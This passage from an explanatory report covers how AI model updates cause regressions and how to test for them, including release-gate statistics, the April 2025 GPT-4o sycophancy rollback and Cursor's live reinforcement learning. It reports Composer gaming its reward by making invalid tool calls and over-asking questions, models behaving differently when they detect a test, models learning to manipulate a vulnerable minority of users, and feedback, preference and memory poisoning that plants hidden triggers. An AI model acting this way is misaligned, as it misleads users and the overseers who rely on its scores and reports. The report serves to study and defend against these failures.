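The old version gets 900 tasks right and the new one 910, so the score rises by a point. But 40 tasks that used to work now fail. Each of them is a negative flip, and the negative flip rate is their share of all *N* items:

NFR = (items right before and wrong now) / *N* = 40 / 1,000 = 4%

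The total score hides these failures because the 50 newly solved tasks more than offset them. Backward transfer also hides them because it compares average scores. A customer whose product depends on some of the 40 failed tasks may not benefit from any of the newly solved ones.

Some flips would happen without the update. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, had two open models answer multiple-choice questions twice, with the same weights and no random choice of words. The only difference was how the software grouped the questions into batches, which slightly changes the rounding in the model's calculations. This changed 0.7% of one model's answers and 0.95% of the other's. Testers should therefore compare the old version with itself first, to see how many flips to expect without an update.

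### Lost ability or changed behaviour

A falling score is easy to misread, as a 2023 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-4 showed. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, which many readers took as proof that GPT-4 had become worse at maths.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% without doing any arithmetic. When they tried numbers that are not prime, the March version still nearly always answered "prime", and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". In their view, neither version could do the task, and the update had replaced one default guess with another.

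Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-prime numbers to the test. The March version scored 84% and the June version scored 51%, which is about what guessing would give. The March version may therefore have had some real ability to tell primes from non-primes after all. Chen and colleagues attributed the gap partly to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. If they are right, part of the drop resembles the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues described.

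*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) also cites the same study's finding that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. A person can easily delete these, but software that runs the model's output automatically will crash.

A changed habit and a lost ability are both regressions for the people they affect, but they need different repairs. A new prompt or a line of code that strips the formatting may fix a changed habit, while a lost ability needs more training or a return to the old version. Testers can often tell the two apart by including items that cover every possible answer, rewording the request, and checking the content separately from the format.

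### How many items a release gate needs

A release gate is a set of tests that an update must pass before it reaches users. Its size determines how small a loss it can detect. Suppose 4% of items flip in one direction or the other, with 2.25% newly wrong and 1.75% newly right, so the new version is worse by half a point. Testers score each item −1 if it is newly wrong, +1 if it is newly right and 0 if nothing changed. The variance of these scores is almost exactly the share of items that flip, 0.04. The number of items needed to detect a drop of size δ is then

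*n* ≈ (*z*_α + *z*_β)² × (share flipping) / δ² = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.04 / 0.005² ≈ 9,900

The value 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% when the new version is no worse, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop when it is real. With 1,000 items, the testers would detect the drop about 20% of the time. Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many items.

Testing both versions on the same items greatly reduces the number of items needed. If the testers gave each version its own random set, and both versions answered about 90% of items correctly, each set would need about 44,500 items.

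Somebody must also decide which answers are right, and this is often the expensive part of testing. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a method in which people mark only items where the two versions give different answers, since the other items cannot affect the difference between the versions' scores. Of the 9,900 items above, people would need to mark only the 400 or so that flip. In the paper's experiments, updates that needed marking took a median of 327 marked answers, compared with 2,906 when people marked a random sample of all items.

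Sometimes an update can be approved without marking any answers. If the two versions disagree on only 0.1% of items, the new one's accuracy can't be more than 0.1 percentage points lower, whatever the right answers are. This was enough to approve 56% of the harmless updates in the experiments. But the method applies where identical answers always get identical scores, as in classification, and Balachandran does not claim that it works for open-ended text scored by a judge. The largest language models in the experiments had 1.4 billion weights.

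### Approving an update because nothing looked wrong

A company might release an update whenever its tests show no statistically significant harm. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, explain why this is a bad rule. Write *D̂* for the measured change in score, σ for its standard error and ε for the largest loss the company will tolerate. The company could release the update under either of these conditions:

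- No detected harm: *D̂* + *z*σ ≥ −ε
- Non-inferiority: *D̂* − *z*σ ≥ −ε

Under the no-detected-harm rule, the company releases the update unless the test shows that the loss exceeds the tolerance. The non-inferiority rule requires evidence that any loss is within the tolerance before release. Suppose the true loss is 20 points, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. With *z* = 1.645, the company would release the update 56% of the time under the no-detected-harm rule and 0.08% of the time under the non-inferiority rule. A smaller and noisier test makes an update whose loss exceeds the tolerance more likely to pass the no-detected-harm rule, so a company that tests carelessly gets more of these updates approved.

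Companies often test an updated model on many slices, such as languages or groups of customers, because the average score can rise even when one slice gets worse. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that lost 2.2 points on one slice, more than the 2-point tolerance, and gained on all the others. Each slice had 512 items. The table gives the share of trials in which the update passed under each rule.

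| Release rule | One slice | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loss is within the tolerance | 41.2% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority on every slice | 2.9% | 2.6% |

The no-detected-harm rule gets worse with more slices because testers who run 32 tests usually require stronger evidence for each alarm, to avoid false alarms. Non-inferiority needs no such correction, because a harmful update is released only if the slice it harms passes, and a 5% test limits the chance of that to 5% however many other slices there are. The update in this simulation was only 0.2 points beyond the tolerance, so releasing it would do little damage, but the rules treat larger losses on small tests in much the same way, as the 20-point example shows.

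Zhang and colleagues recommend that a company develop its candidates on one set of data, pick one, and then test it once against the old version on fresh items. If the candidate fails, the company should keep the old version and may not adjust the candidate and try again on the same items. In a simulation with 100 harmful candidates, releasing any candidate that passed an ordinary 5% test led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

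The disadvantage is that good updates fail too. The researchers tried the procedure on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, not on language models, with a tolerance of 3 points on each digit. Further training on all ten digits raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, yet every candidate in every run failed the gate. There were only about 36 test images per digit, and the test subtracts a safety margin of √(2 ln(1/0.05)/*n*), or 41 points for 36 images. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take more than 6,600 images per digit. Less cautious tests need fewer images, but a company that wants to protect many small groups of users still has to collect a lot of data on each.

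### Small losses that add up

Suppose a company compares each update only with the version it replaces and allows a loss of up to 0.2 percentage points. At one update every five hours, the fastest pace Cursor has reported, a 30-day month contains 144 updates. The allowed losses could add up to 144 × 0.2 = 28.8 points, so a model that starts the month at 90% could end it at 61.2% without any update failing the comparison.

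This is the worst case, in which every update loses as much as the gate allows. If each update were equally likely to gain or lose 0.2 points, the typical change over the month would be 0.2 × √144 = 2.4 points. But the gate doesn't prevent the worst case, and updates trained for the same purpose may well do damage in the same direction. Researchers who study medical software and drug trials call this problem bio-creep, in which each new treatment is acceptably close to the last one, but the newest ends up much worse than the original.

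The usual remedy is to compare every candidate with a fixed reference version as well as with the latest one. This keeps the total loss relative to the reference within one tolerance, however many updates there are. Zhang and colleagues suggest either this or a limit on cumulative loss that each update's loss counts toward, but they test neither.

Testing against a fixed reference requires more test items over time, because the current model's answers differ from the reference's on more and more of them. If 20% of items flip instead of 4%, detecting a half-point drop takes about 49,500 items instead of 9,900. The comparison also doesn't detect the loss of later improvements. If a model gains five points over two weeks and then loses them, it is no worse than the reference, but customers who relied on those gains are worse off. Testers also have to revise old items whenever the facts behind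 them change.

Frequent testing also produces more mistakes. If a gate raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless updates, a month of 144 harmless updates will produce about seven false alarms, and the chance of none is less than one in a thousand. A non-inferiority gate can mistakenly pass updates that it should block. If all 144 updates were just beyond the tolerance, about seven would get through. To keep the chance of any mistake in the month at 5%, the company can divide the 5% among the updates, but each test then needs nearly three times as many items.

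Checking the results while a test is still running has a similar effect. Usama and Qadir simulated a tester who recalculates an ordinary 5% significance test after every five items and stops as soon as the update passes. This tester wrongly approved 33% of updates that were exactly at the limit. Sequential tests, which account for repeated checking, kept wrong approvals below 5%.

This testing is hard to keep up at the pace of Cursor's updates. If 4% of items flip, detecting a loss of 0.2 points takes about 62,000 items per update, before any correction for the number of updates. Very small updates may flip far fewer items, which would reduce the number of items needed proportionally. The items also have to be new, because once a company uses a test set to choose which version to keep, later versions partly depend on that set.

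### Declaring in advance what an update should change

A useful update is supposed to change some answers, so a limit on all changes would block it. Usama and Qadir instead have the developer declare, before training, which inputs the update should affect. They call this region *E* the declared change envelope. The developer publishes a hash of the declaration, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the text later. After training, testers measure leakage, the share of decisions that change outside the envelope:

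λ(*E*) = P( *f*₀(*x*) ≠ *f*₁(*x*) | *x* outside *E* )

Here *f*₀ is the old version and *f*₁ the new one. Nobody has to mark answers, because leakage only measures whether they differ.

The LoRA adapters were trained for three purposes: answering medical questions, answering legal questions, and following a company rule to file science and technology news under business. The test inputs were multiple-choice questions from eleven fields. The table shows leakage with ordinary training and with anchoring, which keeps the new version close to the old one.

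| Purpose of the update | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, anchored | Llama, ordinary | Llama, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Legal questions | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| News filing rule | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

With ordinary training, most of the changed answers were outside the declared area. Total scores barely showed this for the medical and legal updates. The medical update to Qwen raised accuracy on non-medical questions by 1.1 points, while 7.7% of those answers switched between right and wrong. This implies that about 4.4% became right and 3.3% became wrong (negative flips).

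The news rule leaked most, and it lowered accuracy outside its declared area by 7 to 11 points. Part of the cause was that the training data always listed business as option C and science and technology as option D, so the model partly learned to prefer C, even on unrelated questions. Shuffling the options during training removed the loss of accuracy and reduced Qwen's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%.

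Leakage closely followed the KL divergence between the old and new versions on inputs outside the envelope, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across 256 trained variants. *RL's Razor* had measured this divergence on inputs from the new task. Anchoring penalises the divergence during training, much as Kaczér and colleagues' penalty did, and measures it on a sample of ordinary requests without answers. These requests must have the same format as the ones the company wants to protect, but their topic is less important. Replay and smaller training steps either reduced leakage much less than anchoring did or lost part of the intended change. Reinforcement learning leaked less than imitation in all eight matched comparisons, but still changed between 5.0% and 27.3% of answers outside the envelope.

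After anchoring, all six updates in the table had a version that passed a statistical test for leakage below 5%, using 200 to 1,750 unmarked questions. Six retrained versions passed again on questions the researchers had set aside. The method also worked on a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, although it reduced the small medical gain. It usually failed on a Mistral model.

Over a series of updates, the total change outside all the envelopes can't exceed the sum of the individual leakages. If each update may leak 5%, that limit reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer guarantees anything. At one update every five hours, that takes about four days. After four ordinary updates in a row, 19.0% of Qwen's decisions outside every envelope differed from the original model's, compared with 4.3% after four anchored ones.

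Average leakage can also be low when an update causes a serious local failure. One update that taught a model false facts changed only about 5% of answers outside the envelope on average, but about 90% of answers about related subjects. A company has to test related subjects separately. The method also counts improvements outside the envelope as leakage, because it measures where an update changes answers, not whether the changes are good.

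The method did not work for open-ended chat. When the researchers regrouped the requests to an unchanged model, a second model judged that 21.4% of Qwen's responses and 11.4% of Llama's had changed in substance, so no update could pass a 5% or even a 10% limit. Long answers magnify tiny rounding differences because one different word early on can lead to a different answer. A coding assistant that returns whole programs would probably behave more like chat than multiple choice, although testers could check whether the programs pass the same tests.

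### Tests by the companies that build on a model

A provider's tests can't cover every product built on its model, so Chishti and colleagues propose that deployers test new versions themselves. A deployer first writes a production contract, a list of measurable conditions that its product needs. It then groups its test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause and runs each prompt several times. If any group misses its threshold, the deployer reviews the new version before adopting it, and may revise its prompts or switch to a fallback.

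One example is a coding assistant for backend systems. Programs that use a database must pass more than 95% of their tests, all output in JSON (a strict text format that other programs read) must be valid, and the security checks must find no violations. Keeping these requirements separate prevents better database code from offsetting a fault in the JSON.

In a trial with 25 prompts and seven of Anthropic's Claude models, database and login functions stayed fairly stable, while structured output varied a lot. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information. A program written for the older format could fail on any of these changes, even if the content was correct.

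Sonnet 4 also wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed one. Chishti and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had silently changed something, but ordinary randomness in the model's output could explain the difference equally well. They ran each prompt only three to five times, by hand, through a web interface that didn't show exact version numbers. They also compared models of different sizes, and a difference between a small model and a large one is not a regression caused by an update.

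The thresholds were chosen by intuition, and strict ones are hard to verify. If a deployer runs eight security prompts five times each and finds no violations in the 40 runs, the true rate could still be about 7%, even if the runs were independent. As a rule of thumb, *n* runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. To support a claim of fewer than one violation per thousand runs, a deployer would need about 3,000 runs without a violation.

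### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known regression came from an update that had passed most of its tests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened.

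The earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to training that focused too much on short-term feedback and did not account for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives a fuller explanation and also faults the company's review.

The update combined several changes, including ones to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment, and neither account reports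 an experiment that separates the effects.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automatic tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and overall usefulness, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one, and those who got the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but mainly to track progress. No release test measured sycophancy, although some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems.

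Experienced staff also talked to the model before the release, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because the users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

A larger A/B test would not have helped, because the trial measured whether people approved of the answers, and sycophancy can raise approval. Statistics can limit the risk of misjudging a score, but they cannot correct for a score that measures the wrong thing. Testing each change separately could also have missed the harm, since it may have come from the combination.

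The withdrawal took about two days. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI could do this because it had kept the old version and controlled every copy that ChatGPT used.

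OpenAI then promised to change its process. Problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a release, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence was a tester's judgement. The company would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It had not announced this update, but it would announce even subtle ones in future and list their known limitations. These changes address the mistakes that OpenAI described, but they rely on testers to notice problems that the company has not thought to measure.

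### When quality falls and the weights stay the same

Users can also experience a regression when nobody has changed the model. In August and early September 2025, many people complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to faults in the software and machines that run the model.

The most widespread fault sent some requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

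On 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers began inserting wrong tokens, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer. A repair exposed a third fault, which affected at least Claude Haiku 3.5. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next token because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision. It added a temporary fix. In late August 2025, it corrected what it believed was the cause and removed the fix, which exposed a deeper error in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. With this error, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

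Anthropic's tests missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault produced different symptoms on different machines. Small effects are also hard to detect. If a tenth of the requests misrouted at the start of August got a wrong answer, overall accuracy would have fallen by 0.08 points, far less than the half-point drop that the 9,900-item gate could detect.

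The OpenAI and Anthropic cases call for different precautions. OpenAI tested the version it released but did not measure the relevant behaviour. Anthropic's faults depended on how its servers ran the model, so comparing two sets of weights in a laboratory would not have revealed them. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

A later episode combined both problems. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made to its coding product in March and April 2026, none of which altered the model's weights. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and told the model in the system prompt to keep its answers short.

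The system prompt change was a small edit that altered the model's behaviour, and Anthropic detected no regression in several weeks of internal testing. After users complained, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It restored the earlier prompt four days after release. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to release riskier changes gradually.

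## Learning from users in production

When users complained that Claude Code had got worse, Anthropic's engineers investigated and decided what to change. A company can also turn users' reactions into rewards and let training adjust the model's weights, without an engineer choosing each change. Cursor, the code editor, has done this with two of its models, and most public information about this comes from the company's own posts and interviews.

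### Training on accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit whenever she types a character or moves the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, which she can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) explains how Cursor trained the model on users' choices. At the time, the model was handling over 400 million requests a day.

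Cursor wanted to show fewer suggestions that users would reject. One way is to put a filter after the model. According to a 2022 analysis that Jain and colleagues cite, GitHub's Copilot used a small separate model with 11 inputs to score each suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to train the Tab model itself to hold back. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

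0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so training favours showing a suggestion only above that level. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether the model moves to another place in the code.

To raise the average reward *J*, the training procedure estimates its gradient from the recorded suggestions:

∇*J*(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(*a* | *s*, θ) × *R*(*s*, *a*) ]

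Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is what the model did, *R* is the reward, and π is the probability the model gave to that action. The formula holds only for actions that the current model chose. Once an update changes the weights, the existing records are of the previous model's actions, so Cursor has to release the new checkpoint and collect new records. In 2025 each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

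Jain and colleagues report that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Assuming users did a similar amount of work, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came almost entirely from showing users fewer suggestions they didn't accept.

Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how optimising Copilot for acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore also began to count how many of the accepted characters stayed in the code.

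### A new checkpoint every five hours

Composer is a larger Cursor model that carries out whole tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described training it on live use in a repeating cycle:

1. Cursor releases a checkpoint, and software in the editor records how users respond to its work.
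2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and condenses them into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights, and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint on its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

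A cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the training on-policy or close to it. Such training limits forgetting in other studies, but Jackson and colleagues use it because the reward is noisy. They say that training on an older version's output would make the reward harder to use and more likely to reinforce a habit past the point where it helps.

Developers usually train coding models on practice tasks in simulated computers. Cursor does this too, but Jackson and colleagues point out that simulating the person who directs the model is much harder than simulating the machine. Another problem, which Composer 2 research lead Federico Cassano described in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, is that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake and then behaves differently than it would in production.

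New weights usually reach the servers in less than a minute. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion weights, and a full copy takes up about a terabyte. Each training step changes only some of the weights, so Cursor and Fireworks, a company that runs models for other firms, send only the differences, which can be about 20 times smaller than the full model. A server then stops for perhaps 30 seconds to load the new weights. The two companies built this system for simulated training, and Cassano said that Cursor also uses it for live updates.

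Cursor tested the method by giving some users an updated Composer 1.5. Its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses were 10.3% faster. These are Cursor's own figures, and it did not publish the number of users, the length of the test or a margin of error. The first two measures are close to what the training rewards, and a flawed edit may stay in the code because nobody has noticed the flaw.

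### How Composer avoided bad scores

Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to raise its reward in a way the designers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases with live users.

The first involved tool calls, which are requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so invalid calls received no penalty. On a difficult task, a valid attempt usually failed and received a negative reward, so training made valid attempts less likely. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail. The Tab model had similarly learned to show nothing when a user would probably reject its suggestion, but that was the purpose of its training. Cursor corrected the fault in Composer by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

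The second case was harder to fix because the behaviour is sometimes useful. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it was not penalised for code it did not write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not limit how often it asked. The share of responses containing edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues do not give the new formula.

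They argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while real users notice that their work isn't getting done. Two simulated tasks that Cursor later described in *Introducing Composer 2.5* fit the point about simulations. In one, the model had to rebuild a deleted function and recovered part of it from a leftover cache file. In the other, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a programming interface. Cursor found both cases with automated monitoring.

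The argument is weaker for faults that users like or cannot see. A programmer will complain about an assistant that keeps asking questions, but may be happy with code that runs and contains a security hole.

### Why a code editor suits the method

Composer's users usually respond to an edit within an hour, and whether they keep or change the code is informative feedback. A general assistant rarely gets such a clear result. Months may pass before anyone knows whether its advice about a career or an illness was good, and the company may never find out.

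Cursor can also accept capability losses that a general provider could not. Cassano compared a model to a storage drive with limited space, and said Cursor cared only about software engineering inside its own product. He wanted to devote all the model's capacity to that work, which would also make it cheaper to run.

Even here, live training only refines a model that is already good, because people stop using a bad model and the feedback stops too. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks explained in the same interview that a simulation can try one task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, while a live user supplies only one. A failed attempt in the editor also wastes a customer's time, rather than just some computing time as in a simulation. Cassano says live training is also inefficient at present because the processors are idle for long periods until new data arrives. He expects the cycle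 to get longer again as Composer takes on longer tasks, since users will then return less often. Their feedback should be more informative, because they will be judging a finished result.

Jackson and colleagues report no scores showing whether the model kept its general abilities. They mention looking for regressions on Cursor's test suites, but do not publish those results or discuss whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. On-policy training may have limited any losses, though the evidence for this comes from smaller models and much shorter training runs. A customer who uses Composer only for programming may not care if its French gets worse, but if it stopped refusing dangerous requests, that would matter even in a code editor, because people can ask it to write malicious software.

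### Cursor after March 2026

Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5, released in May, does not mention the five-hour cycle, so it is unclear whether the cycle is still running. Cursor trained the model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for Composer 2, and added a new kind of feedback for individual mistakes. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and trains the model towards the answer it would give with the reminder. This is close to the self-distillation method of Shenfeld and colleagues, but uses a hint instead of a worked answer.

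SpaceX acquired Cursor in August for $60 billion, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. By then Cursor and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, had jointly built Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. In August Cursor's website still said that the company released improved checkpoints several times a day, but this description may only have summarised the March post. By 13 November Composer had disappeared from the site's model menu, which listed Grok. On 30 November the editor became Grok Build, as Engadget reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

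The method has spread slightly. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents an open-source version that trains a code-completion model on accepted and rejected suggestions, then runs an A/B test before the new model replaces the old one. The case for live training at Cursor may weaken as its models become more general. The Decoder reported that the company was training a model from scratch for work beyond coding, where feedback is often slower and harder to interpret.

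### When approval rewards the wrong behaviour

Users can mislead a model unintentionally, as they probably did when thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The average rating can also hide harm to a minority. In a 2024 study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users rewarded manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everybody else. A company that tested such a model on typical users would probably have missed the manipulation and approved the model.

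The researchers tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out harmful examples. These measures helped in some cases, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed. Because the users were simulated, the 2% figure is evidence of what can happen but not an estimate of how often it does.

Code has a similar problem, because an insecure edit that nobody notices gets as much reward as a secure one. Occasional mistakes of this kind could teach a model to write less secure code. They are unlikely to make it broadly misaligned, since Wang and colleagues needed mostly insecure examples to cause that. A provider can reduce the risk of insecure code by adding signals that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as automatic security checks.

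### Deliberate poisoning of feedback

An attacker can supply bad feedback on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Almog Hilel and colleagues showed that a single user who could influence a model only by voting its answers up or down could change its behavior for everyone after the next round of training on those votes. They used this to insert false facts and to make the model write code with security flaws. They tested this on their own training setup, not on a company's live product.

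How much bad data an attacker needs depends on the kind of training. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr poisoned the human preferences used to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. They wanted a secret trigger to make the final model obey harmful requests. Poisoning 0.5% of the preferences was enough to make the reward model unreliable when the trigger was present, but getting the final model to obey generally required poisoning about 5%.

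A later result suggests that the percentage of poisoned data can be a misleading measure of risk. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made models produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack used training documents and a harmless behaviour, so it does not show that 250 false ratings could corrupt a live product.

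For Cursor's Tab model, 5% of the traffic would have been 20 million requests a day, which a company should notice. Reaching the same share of the feedback on a rare subject takes far fewer requests. If only 200 sessions in a training round involve the March library, ten of them make up 5% of what the model learns about it in that round. A limit on each account's total traffic would not catch this, so a provider also has to check how much of the feedback on each subject comes from a few accounts.

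Other filters can flag groups of accounts that vote alike, or compare votes with evidence such as whether the code passes its tests. Measurements inside the model, like those Wang and colleagues used, may also give early warning. An ordinary release gate is a weak defence against a hidden trigger, because the updated model behaves normally on every test that doesn't contain the trigger. Jackson and colleagues describe no protection against deliberate poisoning, though a company has good reason to keep such details private.

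### Poisoned memory records

An attacker can change an assistant's behaviour without any training by adding a false record to its memory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites an earlier attack that used only ordinary queries to store a malicious record in more than 95% of attempts and change the agent's later behaviour in about 70%. Those tests took place under conditions favourable to the attack. It was much less effective when the researchers repeated it on agents that handled medical records and already had legitimate entries in memory.

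The study also tested filters that score how trustworthy each record is. The threshold was hard to set, because a strict filter could reject every record and a lenient one missed subtle attacks. *A-MemGuard* (2025) retrieves several related records, compares what each would lead the agent to do, and treats a record as suspect if its result differs from the rest. In the developers' own tests, this reduced successful attacks by more than 95%. The comparison needs enough legitimate records on the same subject, so it should protect a new or rarely used memory less well.

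### Whose sessions may be used for training

A setting called Privacy Mode lets Cursor's users choose whether the company may train on their data. When it is off, Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company to store code, prompts and editor actions and train its models on them. When it is on, Cursor promises not to train on customer data, according to a copy of the policy saved in September 2026 by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks policy changes.

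More than half of Cursor's users had Privacy Mode on, according to a company security page quoted in a forum thread, *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*. Live training therefore draws on a minority of users, who may not resemble the rest because firms with confidential code have more reason to turn the setting on. A model could improve for the users who supply feedback while getting worse for others, such as programmers at a bank.

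GitHub makes a similar distinction by account type. Its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) allows the company to train on individual users' prompts, outputs and code snippets unless they opt out, but not on data from accounts provided by an organisation. Individuals who never open the settings therefore agree by default, and their sessions may also contain code or personal details belonging to someone else, such as a client, who was never asked.

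These rules depend on the company keeping the data separate. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported an internal inquiry conducted while SpaceX was buying the company. Storing sessions also creates a risk whether or not anyone trains on them. In November 2026, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* disclosed that an attacker had obtained an access key Cursor had issued to Fireworks. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reported that the attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. All the records came from users with Privacy Mode off, and some contained passwords or access keys, though Cursor said this affected fewer than 0.01% of customers.

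### Whether a model can unlearn a session

Users who withdraw permission to train on their data can usually stop future training, but that doesn't remove what a model has already learned. Anthropic, which in 2025 began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats, tells them that withdrawing permission does not affect models it has already trained. Cursor's listing in Slack's app directory promises to delete a user's data from databases and backups on request, but deleting a stored session does not change a model's weights.

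The exact remedy is to restore a checkpoint from before the session and repeat the later training without it. If the model is updated every five hours, a removal request made a month after the session would mean redoing 144 updates. Even that would not fully remove the session's influence, because later users responded to models the session had already helped change.

"Unlearning" methods adjust a model's existing weights to suppress chosen material, which takes less compute than retraining. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that methods designed to keep the model useful left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in place. Compressing the models' weights to 4 bits raised that figure to 83%, because unlearning had changed the weights so little that many rounded to the same 4-bit values as the original weights.

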